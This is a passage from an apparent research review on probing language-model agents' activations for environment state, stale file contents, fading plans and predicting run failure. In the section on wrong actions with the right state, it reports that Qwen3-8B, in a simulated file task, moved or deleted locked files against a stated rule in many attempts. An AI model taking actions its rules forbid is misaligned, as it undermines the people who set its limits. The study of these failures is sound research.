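| Does `utils/dates.py` exist now? | The list of files in the saved version | Most paths that the transcript mentions do exist |
| Is the version of `config.py` that the agent read at step 4 still current? | A comparison of the file at both steps | The number of steps and edits since then |
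| Does `load()` take the argument `encoding`? | The function's definition in the saved version | What functions with this name usually take |

For testing whether a probe can decode if a file exists, the informative files are those the agent creates, deletes or renames during the run. The same path should appear among both the positive and the negative cases, because otherwise the probe can learn which names sound plausible. For testing whether it can decode a function's arguments, the informative functions are those whose arguments the agent changes. Many of these repositories are public, so a model may have memorized the original arguments during training and never use the file.

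Answering the second question requires a reliable test of whether a file has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes one, used in a system that corrects outdated text in an agent's context. The system computes a fingerprint of each file from its contents, so any edit changes the fingerprint. If the agent read only part of the file, the system checks whether the edit overlaps the lines the agent read. This test provides the label the probe needs, although it wasn't designed for probing.

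Since every repository has different files, the probe needs a second input that states the fact being tested, like the encoded sentences that Li, Nye and Andreas used for beakers. Researchers could then test the probe on repositories that were not in its training data. A natural place to read the third fact is the token just before the agent writes the function's arguments, because what the agent writes next should depend on that fact.

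Ravulapalli and Chadha set a small precedent for probing what a program contains. They gave six models Python programs to follow and asked for the value of a variable. On trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the values present. But 29 to 41% of the time the recovered value was the model's second choice, and the probe did not beat the model's output scores in any of the six models. A study of file contents should include the same comparison, since a probe that adds nothing to the output scores may just be a more laborious way of reading them.

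### When the old version is still in the context

Editing a file does not remove its old text from the transcript. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an agent maintains the code of a shop. It reads a configuration file that sets the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no. They call an observation o_i of a file R stale at step j if it is still in the context C_j but no longer matches the file:

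stale(o_i, j) ⇔ o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

This case can't show whether the agent tracks changes, because nothing in its context mentions 50. It could if the agent made the change itself. Suppose the agent reads the file at step 4, sets the threshold to 50 at step 9, and starts writing a test for an order of 60 at step 20. Both 100 and 50 are then in its context, and if the agent tracks the change, a probe at step 20 should give 50 the higher probability.

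Success would still prove little if the most recent number were always the right one. The probe's training and test data should therefore mix several histories:

| What happens after the agent reads 100 | Current value | Last value mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The agent sets it to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent sets it to 50, then a log prints the old value | 50 | 100 |
| The agent sets it to 50, then restores the file with `git checkout` | 100 | 50 |

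A probe that always picks the last value mentioned is right only in the first two rows, and one that always picks the first value is right only in the first and last. Only a probe that reads the current state gets all four right. The roles of 50 and 100 should also be swapped between runs, so that neither is usually the current value.

Ordinary accuracy can hide a failure here. Suppose the probe has 20 possible values to choose from and splits its probability evenly between 50 and 100. It will be right about half the time, ten times the chance rate, but it has only found which values the text gives for this setting. A better score is the margin

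m = log p(current) − log p(stale),

which is zero for such a probe and negative for one that prefers the old value.

Two studies have run versions of this test, with opposite results. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a user changes a preference several times in conversation, and the model must then give the latest one. When the model answered with an old value, a linear probe on the final token still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the probes gave the current value only 3.2 to 6.4%. Since the other 20 candidates together received at most 15 to 18%, the probes on average gave the current value a much higher probability than the value the model had named.

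The models may have answered wrongly because they attended too much to old values. In Qwen, the share of attention that went to old values instead of the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher on these failures than on correct answers, after controlling for prompt length. Repeating an old value near the question was especially harmful, raising the rate of old-value errors to between 75.5% and 94.5%. Agent transcripts often repeat old values in this way, for example when a diff prints the deleted line.

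*Computation, Not Memory* found that probes were much weaker in its file-system task. The first observation lists which of four files are locked. Later, a background job locks or unlocks a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history.

The near tie between the probes and the word-based classifier in that study averages over two different situations. When a file's lock had not switched since the text last stated whether it was locked, linear probes on Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 to 0.97. After an odd number of switches, which makes the stated value wrong, they scored 0.47 to 0.69. When the model answered without reasoning first, the AUROC of its own answers also fell, from 0.99 to 0.28, which is well below chance, so it usually gave the outdated value. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the AUROC after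 an odd number of switches was 0.77.

A probe could have shown on the switched files that the model does more than repeat the text. The paper compared pairs of histories that differed only in the starting value of a lock that later switched, and the word-based classifier never ranked them in the right order. But the probes did little better than chance on the switched files.

The results probably differ because the new preference appears in the text of Guo and colleagues' conversations, so the model only has to choose the right mention. After a lock switches, its new value never appears in the text. Coding agents encounter both situations. A command that sets the threshold to 50 contains the new value, but `git checkout` restores the old value without showing it. Researchers should therefore report the rows of the table separately.

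In the lock experiments, some pairs of histories differed only in the old value of a lock, and Qwen3-8B's answer about the lock and its next command both followed that outdated value. Copying activations from one history into the other showed that the answer and the command relied on different tokens. Activations at the earlier history accounted for up to 81% of the effect on the command, while activations at the words of the question accounted for 74% of the effect on the answer. A probe that reads the words of an added question may therefore miss the information that guides the agent's action.

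An agent can also have information that a value is out of date without having the new one. Liu and colleagues let agents read altered files, then restored the originals without telling them. Three frontier models answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly, compared with 40 of 40 when nobody had altered the files. With a warning that a file had changed, they answered 23 to 31 correctly. One model, GLM 5.2, was right in 17 of 18 cases where it read a file again after the warning, and in 6 of 22 where it didn't. Whether a file has changed is thus a separate fact from what it now contains, and is worth its own probe. An agent that represents the change should read the file again before relying on the old value.

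### Web pages

No published study appears to have trained probes on a web agent's activations to read the elements of a page, the values in a form or the agent's position on a site. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "probes" to mean questions asked of models about a series of screens, such as the order in which the screens appeared.

The labels for such a study now exist. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten imitation websites, including a shop, a mail program and a calendar, with 1,800 tasks. Behind each site, a program keeps an exact state and draws every page from it. At each step the state records two things:

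- the agent's position in the interface, including the address, search terms, filters and open pop-up windows
- the facts about each item that the site has shown the agent so far, such as a product's price or seller

The team used these records to find out where agents go wrong. Three small agents each completed 34 to 37% of the tasks, but they differed in where they failed. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49% vs. 43%), but GUI-Owl finished the task more often once it had found the item (79% vs. 74%).

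The list of what each page displays is the most useful part for probing. Suppose an agent is looking for a bag from a particular seller. The results page shows each bag's title and price, but only the bag's own page shows the seller. After the agent opens one bag's page and returns to the results, it can see that bag's price but no longer its seller. It has never seen the sellers of the bags it hasn't opened. A probe's accuracy on those unseen sellers shows how well it can do by guessing, which gives the researcher a baseline at every step. Guessing should be hard on many of the tasks, because the team added decoys that match the target on the results page and differ only in details that page doesn't show.

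The four open-weight agents, however, keep only their last three to five screenshots, and their runs average 19 to 35 actions. A few steps after the agent leaves the bag's page, the seller is no longer in the model's input unless the agent wrote it down. The seller would then become undecodable because the agent program had deleted the screenshot. To study what the model itself retains, a researcher would have to change the agents to keep every page in the context.

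The imitation sites have no content that changes by itself, unlike many live sites. This makes them less realistic but suits a first study of facts that only the agent can change.

Text-based browsers would suit models that don't process images. In *LoWAgent* (2026), each observation numbers the page's links and forms and gives the current value of every form field. Decoding a value stated in the latest observation would show only that the model can read. Decoding what a link number refers to is a better test, because link 7 is usually a different link on each page, and if the earlier pages stay in the transcript, the probe has to find what the number refers to now.

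## Does the decodable state fade during an episode, and does it fade before the agent acts wrongly?

Suppose a probe reads the brass key's location correctly in 90% of runs at step 5 and 85% at step 23. The drop alone doesn't show whether the agent's record of the key has weakened slightly, a lot or not at all, because the accuracy a classifier can reach without tracking the key also changes during an episode.

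### Correcting for a moving floor

Researchers can also compute Garg's share of headroom, introduced for Othello, one step at a time. With A, F and C as the probe's accuracy, the floor and the ceiling at a given step, the floor-corrected accuracy is

U = (A − F) / (C − F).

Three invented cases show how much U can differ from the raw accuracy. Each cell gives the value at step 5, then at step 23.

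| What changes | Accuracy A | Floor F | Ceiling C | Corrected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text gives more clues about the key | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1 → 1 | 0.75 → 0.25 |
| Recent text gives fewer clues | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Other people start moving the key unseen | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.75 |

In the first case, raw accuracy drops by five points, but the probe loses two thirds of its advantage over the simpler cues. In the other two cases, raw accuracy drops more, but the corrected score stays level.

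The correction also magnifies noise. With 400 test runs and an accuracy of 0.85, the standard error of A is about 0.018. At a floor of 0.80, the headroom is 0.20, so the standard error of U is five times larger, about 0.09, and the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.43. This interval does not include any error in the floor.

A model can also look forgetful because the value stated in the text has gone out of date. In *Computation, Not Memory*, the probes decoded whether a file was locked well while the stated value was current, but did little better than chance after an odd number of switches had made it wrong. Switches accumulate after the text states a value, so the probes' average accuracy would fall with time even if the stated value stayed equally decodable.

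A short calculation shows how far the floor falls. After every second command, a background job switches the lock of one of four files. A rule that repeats the last stated value is right whenever that file's lock has since switched an even number of times. If the job picks files at random, the probability of this after k switches is

(1 + (1/2)^k) / 2,

which gives 100%, 75%, 62.5% and 56% for zero to three switches. Five turns contain two or three switches, so the rule's accuracy should drop to about 0.6.

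Just after the text states a value, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so there is no gap for tracking to explain and U is undefined. A few turns later the gap is wide, but the probes' poor results on switched locks suggest that they capture little of it. A decline in their average accuracy would therefore come mainly from the locks changing, and there is little sign that the model ever had an up-to-date record that could fade.

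Written reasoning raises the floor, because an agent that keeps noting "the key is in the drawer" makes the answer easy to find in the text. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) avoids this by having its agent write a single action token at each step, with no reasoning. Its state probes beat chance by 0.30 to 0.43, but chance is lower than the floor, so part of that gap could come from simpler cues.

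### Declines without state loss

Even the corrected score can fall while the agent's record of the environment is intact. This could happen, for example, if the researcher trained the probe on early steps and the activations at later steps represent the same fact differently.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions asked with no preceding conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the classifier ranked false answers above true ones.

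The team trained a more robust classifier by adding opposite-day examples to its training data. In later conversations, it still worked on general science questions, but its ranking reversed again on questions about the subject of the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

A probe that is reliably wrong shows that the information is still there, since flipping its answers turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. The general facts stayed stable, so a researcher studying agents might test an old probe on something that never changes, such as which room contains the desk, and wrongly conclude that it still works for the key. The best test is to train a new probe on late steps. If it reads the key's location as well as the old probe did early on, the information has changed form and the agent has not lost it. However, these conversations also changed the model's answers, so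 they are not a pure case of one belief stored in two ways.

Another possible reason is that the agent has more facts to track. An agent that has edited two files by step 5 may have edited 20 by step 50. If the score requires every fact to be right, it falls even when each fact stays equally decodable. At 98% accuracy per fact, five facts are all right 90% of the time, but 20 facts are all right only 67% of the time.

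Tracking more facts may also be harder in itself. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) asked ChatGPT to list the state of a small environment after every step, and the answers got worse as the steps went on. To separate the effect of the state's growing complexity from that of elapsed steps, it compared n steps in a setting that was already complex with k + n steps in the original one. Complexity did not explain the whole decline. With probes, the simplest control is to track the same set of facts throughout every run.

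An agent may also stop representing facts it no longer needs for its goal, as the container tasks suggested, so a study should include some facts that the agent needs until the end of the episode.

Average probe accuracy can also fall because easy runs finish early. Suppose half the runs are easy, have an accuracy of 95%, and end at step 10, while the other half are hard and stay at 75% throughout. The average is 85% up to step 10 and 75% after it, although accuracy hasn't fallen in any run. Measuring the change within each run avoids this problem, but only works for runs long enough to have both an early and a late reading, and those tend to be the hard ones.

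Finally, the two readings may come from different points in the agent's cycle, a problem already seen with the grid maps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the accuracy of probes for whether an agent had a key fell from 100% before the agent reasoned about its move to 89.5% afterward. For whether a door was open, accuracy fell from 100% to 88.6%.

### Does a plan fade?

Agents often write a plan early and need it for many steps. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how long a plan continues to affect an agent's activations. They first published the study in June 2026 as *Plans Don't Persist*, and they interpret the result much more cautiously in the revision.

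They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 household tasks in ALFWorld. Before its second action, a message asked the agent to list the physical actions it would take, and the agent replied with a plan. After the run, the two researchers fed the model the same history again, with the same thoughts, actions and observations, but without the request and the plan. At each step they compared the activation of the last token in the two versions:

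contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

where h_A comes from the history with the plan and h_B from the history without it. The contrast is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Before the plan, the contrast was below 10⁻⁸, as expected for identical histories. Averaged across 15 layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold fall in one step. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell 5.6-fold on 20 tasks. The June version took this as evidence that agents do not carry their plans forward and depend on the plan staying in the context.

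The revision no longer draws that conclusion. At the first measurement, the planning exchange is the most recent difference between the histories, but by the second, both histories end with the same action and observation. The activations would therefore probably become more alike even if the deleted exchange had been unrelated to the task. Replacing the exchange with unrelated text of the same length would test this, and Mehta and Datta list that control among those still missing.

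The plan can also appear in the history that is supposed to lack it. After planning to heat a mug, an agent may write "next I should heat the mug", and the replay keeps that thought in both histories. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which restate their plans at length. Mehta and Datta call this the reasoning-trace confound.

The first solution deleted earlier reasoning only from the history without the plan. The June version reported that this recovered 163% of the signal. But deleting text from only one history makes the two histories differ for reasons unrelated to the plan. In the run that used this method, the contrast was already 0.0199 at layer 32 before the agent had written any plan. The revision therefore does not count the increase as recovered signal, and says that any such edit must apply to both histories.

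The timing also varies between models. In Qwen3-32B, over longer episodes, the contrast grew to about 0.13 by the last measured steps.

The study's baseline for elapsed time is a good model for work on environment state. A linear model trained on layer 32 predicted the size of the contrast on new tasks with an R² of 0.847, while a baseline that used only the number of steps since the plan reached 0.575. The activations therefore contained some information beyond elapsed time, though less than 0.847 alone would suggest. The step number was almost perfectly decodable at that layer, with an R² of 0.978, so a probe may seem to predict anything that changes steadily during an episode just by tracking the step number.

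A separate experiment tested what happens when the program deletes old messages. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. When it kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. The June version attributed this 34.7-point drop to removing the plan from the context. But the program had also deleted old actions and observations, and keeping the plan in the context did not help, with success at 20.7%. Reminding the agent of its plan whenever a probe indicated a need gave 24.7%.

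So the missing plan cannot explain much of the loss. The obvious alternative is that the agent lost its record of what it had seen and done, but the experiment did not test this by restoring only that record. If so, the agent did lose information about the environment's state, but because the program deleted it from the context, not because it faded inside the model.

Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which a judge model flagged the agent as having departed from its plan. The contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first departure, and the fall came before the departure in 74.2% of these runs. However, the contrast falls steeply after one action in all six types of task, so the fall would usually come before a later departure even if the two were unrelated. To show a connection, the researchers would have to compare these runs with ones in which the agent kept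 to its plan.

An experimenter could adapt the replay method to the brass key by changing "desk drawer" to "hall closet" at step 3 and leaving the rest of the transcript alone, provided no later text mentions the location. The two histories would then have the same structure and almost the same length. A difference in the activations at step 15 would therefore have to come from the key's location, but it would not show that the agent uses the location.

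### Which fails first, the written state or the action?

It is easier to study whether an agent loses track of the state before it acts wrongly when the agent writes down its view of the world. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built an agent that keeps a structured description of the environment and makes three model calls at every step. The first reads the description and chooses an action, the second updates the description from the new observation, and the third checks the action but cannot change it. A simulator records the true state for comparison.

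The agent worked in three simulated settings: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools that need each other's outputs. The two main models were GPT-4o mini (2024) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025). The number of facts to track had a large effect. In the object task, with a limit of 40 steps at every state size, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at the smallest size, 5, and never at 20 or above.

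Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the point where success drops. Fidelity is the agreement between the description and the true state. The written state counts as failed at the first step where average fidelity over the latest h steps is below one half. The action counts as failed at the first step where the agent tries something the true state does not allow.

| Setting | Model | Runs | State first | Same step | Action first |
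|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Objects | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Doors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Doors | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Tools | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The median lead was two steps in every row. The hypothesis about agents predicts this order, but the agent's design makes it likely anyway. The call that chooses the action reads the written description, so errors in the description lead almost automatically to bad actions. An ordinary agent chooses its actions from the whole transcript and may get a fact right even if its notes are wrong. If a fact fades from the activations at one token, the effect may be even smaller, because the model can look the fact up again.

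The table also includes only failed runs in which both kinds of failure occurred, so it doesn't show how often the written state drops below half in successful runs. If it did so in three quarters of them, the drop would be useless as a warning. *World Model Science* (2026) defines a measure of the gap between the validity of an agent's current action and the accuracy of the world state that its behaviour implies. A positive gap means that the action is still valid although the agent's picture of the world is wrong. Counting how often such a gap closes without any failure would give the rate of false alarms.

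### Does a two-step lead fit the fidelity curve?

Song and Cai also report the average fidelity just before the first invalid action. Across the six rows, the ranges are:

| Steps before the invalid action | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79–88% |
| 2 | 63–73% |
| 1 | 49–58% |
| 0 | 37–46% |

A run that followed these averages would cross one half at the invalid action or only one step before it. But a median lead of two steps means that at least half the runs crossed it two or more steps before the action. Whether both results can be true depends on the window h, which the paper does not state.

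With h = 1, they can both be true if the runs differ sharply. In the row where fidelity averages 73% two steps before the action, half the runs would have to be below 50% and the other half average more than 96%.

With h = 2, the average fidelity over two and three steps before the action is 71% to 80.5%, depending on the row. If half the runs are below 50%, the average over all runs must be below 75% even if the other half are perfect, but four of the six rows exceed 75%. A longer window would include earlier steps, when fidelity was presumably higher, so it would make the mismatch worse.

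The numbers could still be consistent if many runs crossed the threshold early and then recovered, but in those runs the crossing would not be a lasting loss of state. The two tables might also cover slightly different sets of runs. Fidelity clearly falls before the invalid action in all six rows, but the exact lead of two steps is much less certain.

### One wrong fact can be enough

The same two researchers, Song and Cai, got a different result for tool use in *Ask the World Before Acting*, where the agent could use steps to check its beliefs against the environment. They recorded when the accuracy of the agent's stated beliefs fell below 60% and when its actions broke down.

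| Tasks | Episodes | Beliefs first | Same step | Actions first | Mean lead | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2,210 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 1.3% | +2.42 | 0 |
| Tool use | 603 | 49.6% | 0% | 50.4% | +1.45 | −2 |

The average lead is positive in both rows, but in tool use the actions broke down first in just over half of the episodes. Song and Cai explain this by noting that a tool call fails if the agent wrongly believes it has an input the tool needs, even if the agent is right about everything else. An agent that tracks ten facts can be 90% accurate and still choose an impossible action.

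In a test of fading state, an average over all decodable facts could stay high until after the agent has failed, because the one fact that mattered was a small part of the average. For the locked chest, the researcher should track the key's location and perhaps whether the chest is locked, but not facts about the furniture.

The spatial result is also weaker evidence of decline than the mean suggests. Belief accuracy in those environments often started near or below the 60% threshold, so a low score could precede a failed action without having fallen. Objects, doors and routes could also change independently of the agent, and some of its beliefs became wrong because it had not seen the change rather than because it had failed to retain information.

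*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" only when the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version. It labels a failure as drift only after ruling out other causes, such as a fact missing from the context or a reasoning error made with the right value, and it excludes cases it cannot settle. Labels like these would make the leads in both of Song and Cai's studies easier to interpret.

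It is still unclear why the action failed before the state in only 2% of the tool runs in the collapse study but in about half of those in the environment-probing study. GPT-4o mini was one of the models in the first study and the only agent model in the second. The thresholds alone cannot explain the difference, because the collapse study used a lower one for state failure, which should have made the state fail later and the action fail first more often. The choice of runs may explain it, since the collapse study counted only failures near the point where success drops. The environments also change in different ways. The order of failure in tool use will remain an open question until someone runs both analyses on the same episodes.

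### Wrong actions with the right state

Agents also act wrongly when their state information is correct. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning in *Computation, Not Memory*, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files. Of the 112 violations that involved log files, 106 (about 95%) concerned files that the text had last described as locked and that had stayed locked since, so outdated lock information had not misled the agent in those cases. In a related test, the model answered questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly.

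Giving the agent the correct state helped only partly. On a fixed set of saved histories, the model broke the rule in 49% of its attempts when it did not reason. With an accurate table of every file's lock and location placed just before the command, it broke the rule in 32%. With its own reasoning, the rate was 6%. The table also led the agent to attempt more moves, so the total number of violations did not fall. The model seems to use its reasoning both to work out the state and to connect that state to what it is allowed to do.

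*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes the same kind of error on a smaller scale. In three illustrative failures, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved that way regardless.

Outdated state does cause errors when the task requires updating it. The lock study selected 75 histories in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced that the file's lock had switched. An agent that could see its earlier notes but did not reason hardly reacted to the change, moving the file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with 36 when nothing had switched. When it reasoned first, it moved the file in 21 cases after a switch, compared with 52 without one.

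In all 21 of these remaining errors, the file's lock had also switched earlier, and the model's reasoning led to the wrong conclusion that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut such errors from 26 to 13. This suggests that the model had mixed up two similar events, which would produce a wrong state even if nothing had faded.

The violation rate also rose from 22.8% in eight-turn episodes to 28.5% in sixteen-turn episodes when the agent did not reason, and from 1.4–2.3% to 1.7–4.8% when it did. In the longer episodes, keeping all the earlier reasoning in the context gave the lowest rate. The locks also switched more often in those episodes, so the rise could come from having more changes to combine rather than from the passage of time.

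An early-warning study therefore has to record, for each wrong action, whether the agent had the relevant fact right. If most failures resemble the 106 violations, even a perfect measure of state loss would miss them.

### Are models that track state better also better agents?

If losing track of state causes many failures, models that are good at tracking it should tend to be good agents. *WMIP*, called WMF-AM in an earlier version, tests this across 18 models. In a typical item, three people start with some points, three to seven gains, losses and transfers follow, and the model must give one person's final total. It may write at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps.

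The models answered 31.7% of these items correctly, compared with 84.9% of single-step sums. Accuracy fell from 44.4% on sequences of three updates to 0.8% on sequences of 100. On separate questions about one person's total at different moments, the models correctly answered 53.3% of those about the total after that person's first update and 30.0% of those about the total after the third.

The study then compared the scores with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. It used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For state tracking, τ was between 0.42 and 0.45, depending on which leaderboard score the study used. Without ties, a τ of 0.45 means that the two scores rank about 72% of pairs in the same order.

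Single-step arithmetic had a higher τ than state tracking, at 0.69 to 0.74. The difference was too uncertain to show that arithmetic is the better predictor, but the result gives no reason to single out state tracking. Models that are better at one task tend to be better at many others, and that alone would produce a positive correlation.

The format also distorted some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 main items right because it hit the 16-token limit every time. With 512 tokens and credit for the last number it wrote, it got all 60 right. Without the four models that hit the limit most often, state tracking was the slightly better of the two predictors, but the difference was again uncertain.

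Even a strong correlation across models would not show whether state loss predicts failure within an episode. A model could track state well on average and still fail mostly in runs where its record of the environment was correct. To test this, researchers have to compare runs by the same model on the same task.

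## Can a probe tell in advance that a run will fail?

A probe for failure can have the same form as a probe for the brass key, but it learns from different labels. The label for failure usually comes from the end of the run and applies to every step. A failure probe can therefore be accurate without reading anything about the environment. It might detect that the task is hard, that the run has gone on for a long time, or that the agent keeps repeating a command, so high accuracy doesn't show that the agent has lost track of anything.

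The probes in *Claim Laundering* (2026) fall in between. They predict whether an agent's last step took effect, which is a fact about the environment, but a failed step need not make the run fail, since the agent can often repeat it. On open models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. The paper warns that obvious cues in the text could explain the perfect scores on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. ALFWorld, for example, answers an impossible command with "Nothing happens". The results on phone screens are more interesting, because the long screen descriptions only imply that a step failed. There the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59.

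### Failure three steps ahead

The highest scores for predicting the failure of a whole run come from *Goal-Drift Probes*, an ICML 2026 study of a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld. One linear probe identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Another predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far above a baseline that used the agent's behaviour and controls that used random projections or shuffled labels. The study repeated the prediction under several conditions:

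| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original test | 0.989 |
| After removing step number from the activations | at least 0.939 at every layer |
| Types of task left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two new collections of runs with other random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld tasks | 0.88–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B as the agent | 0.97–0.98 |

The correction for step number matters because an ALFWorld episode ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps, so failed runs are long. The correction removes only what a linear function of the step number t can predict, so curved functions of t can remain. For example, if the readings are spread evenly over steps 1 to 21, a coordinate equal to (t − 11)² has zero correlation with t. The correction doesn't change this coordinate, even though it separates the middle of a run from its ends. Comparing failed and successful runs at the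 same step would avoid the problem.

The study's abstract does not define failure. It uses both "trajectory failure" and "failing action", and the result would mean different things under each. A warning three steps before a particular wrong action would be impressive. But if the study counted back from the end of the run, nearly all readings from failed runs would come from just before the step limit, while those from successful runs would come from whenever the agent finished.

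The abstract reports that the task can be decoded and that failure can be predicted. It doesn't report that the task becomes harder to decode before a failure, so it also doesn't show that the agent's goal fades.

The study compared the probe directions for different kinds of failure, found cosines of at least 0.79 between them, and concluded that there is a single "about-to-fail" axis. Some similarity would arise anyway, because each kind of failure is compared with successful runs. Suppose each direction runs from the average activation of successful runs, s, to the average for one kind of failure, a or b. If a, b and s are perpendicular and equally long, then

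cos(a − s, b − s) = |s|² / (2|s|²) = 0.5,

even though the two kinds of failure have nothing in common. So 0.5 may be a fairer baseline for the 0.79 than zero. A shared side effect of failing, such as a long transcript, would also make the directions similar.

### Labelling each step by what could still happen

Giving every step the run's final outcome is crude, since a failed run may have gone well for most of its length. *From Actions to Understanding* gives an example from ALFWorld in which an agent looking for toilet paper searches sensibly at first, then invents a drawer that doesn't exist and tries to use it. The study labels each step separately. From step t it lets the agent, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, finish the task N times, and averages the final rewards:

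r_t = (1/N) Σ_i r(τ_t, e_i),

where τ_t is the run so far and e_i is one sampled continuation.

A method called conformal prediction then turns these rewards into labels by comparing them with rewards from steps already classed as successful or failing. A step is labelled successful if its reward is above roughly the lowest tenth of rewards for successful steps and above roughly nine tenths of those for failing steps. The rule for failure is the reverse. This keeps each kind of labelling error below 10% if the new steps resemble the reference steps, but it doesn't limit the probe's own errors. Steps that fit neither rule get no label, which removes ambiguous cases and makes the remaining steps easier for the probe to classify.

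Linear probes at four layers classified 83 to 100% of the labelled steps correctly on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50 to 100% on unfamiliar ones, and 60 to 95% in ALFWorld. The test sets were probably small, since every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 cases per step. With 20 cases, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

The early labels also come close to measuring task difficulty. At step 1 in ScienceWorld, the agent only replies "OK" to its instructions. A continuation sampled at step 2 is therefore almost a fresh attempt, and the average reward is close to the agent's usual reward on that task. The probes were 100% accurate at this point in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, their accuracy was 95% at step 2 and between 60% and 90% at later steps, where the labels depend more on what the agent has done.

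In the same study, adding the "success" direction to the activations at step 3 in ScienceWorld raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1%. This is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the gain is small and the study calls the result preliminary.

### Stopping runs that look doomed

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used failure probes to save computation. They tested three small models on WebShop and on TextCraft, a game in which the agent crafts items from recipes. Each model made 800 runs in each environment. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe read the activations at the last token of the agent's action, and the program stopped the run if the predicted risk of failure was too high.

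The main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded, which can happen at any of the six checks. Two checks that each stop 2% of the successful runs will together stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. The team therefore tuned all six thresholds together to keep a chosen share of the successful runs. With a target of 90%, the method cut the number of generated tokens by 24.7% to 60.2%, depending on the model and environment.

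In TextCraft the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In WebShop the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591 and reached 0.896 by round 3. A monitor that used only behaviour, such as the probability of the agent's tokens and the number of error messages, saved far fewer tokens than one that used activations. In the WebShop case, with a target of 95%, it saved 9.9% of the tokens, while the activation monitor saved 41.6%.

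None of those behavioural features measures how hard the task is, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe detects that a run is going badly or that the task is hard. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the data split, but the probe can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a request with many requirements, and apply them to new tasks.

### Two tasks and twenty runs

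Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how well a predictor can do using only task difficulty. An agent attempted two repair tasks from the Django software project ten times each, solving `django-10914` nine times and `django-10973` once. Without using any information from the individual run, the predictor assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easier task and 0.9 to every attempt at the harder one.

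There are ten failed and ten successful runs, and AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | correct |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900. The predictor scores this high because it identifies the harder task. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.500 and the predictor can't help decide which attempt to stop.

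In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross, with w = Σ_u P_u N_u / (Σ_u P_u · Σ_u N_u),

where P_u and N_u are the numbers of failed and successful runs for model–task combination u. A_within uses only pairs from the same combination, A_cross uses all the others, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same combination. In the example w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82.

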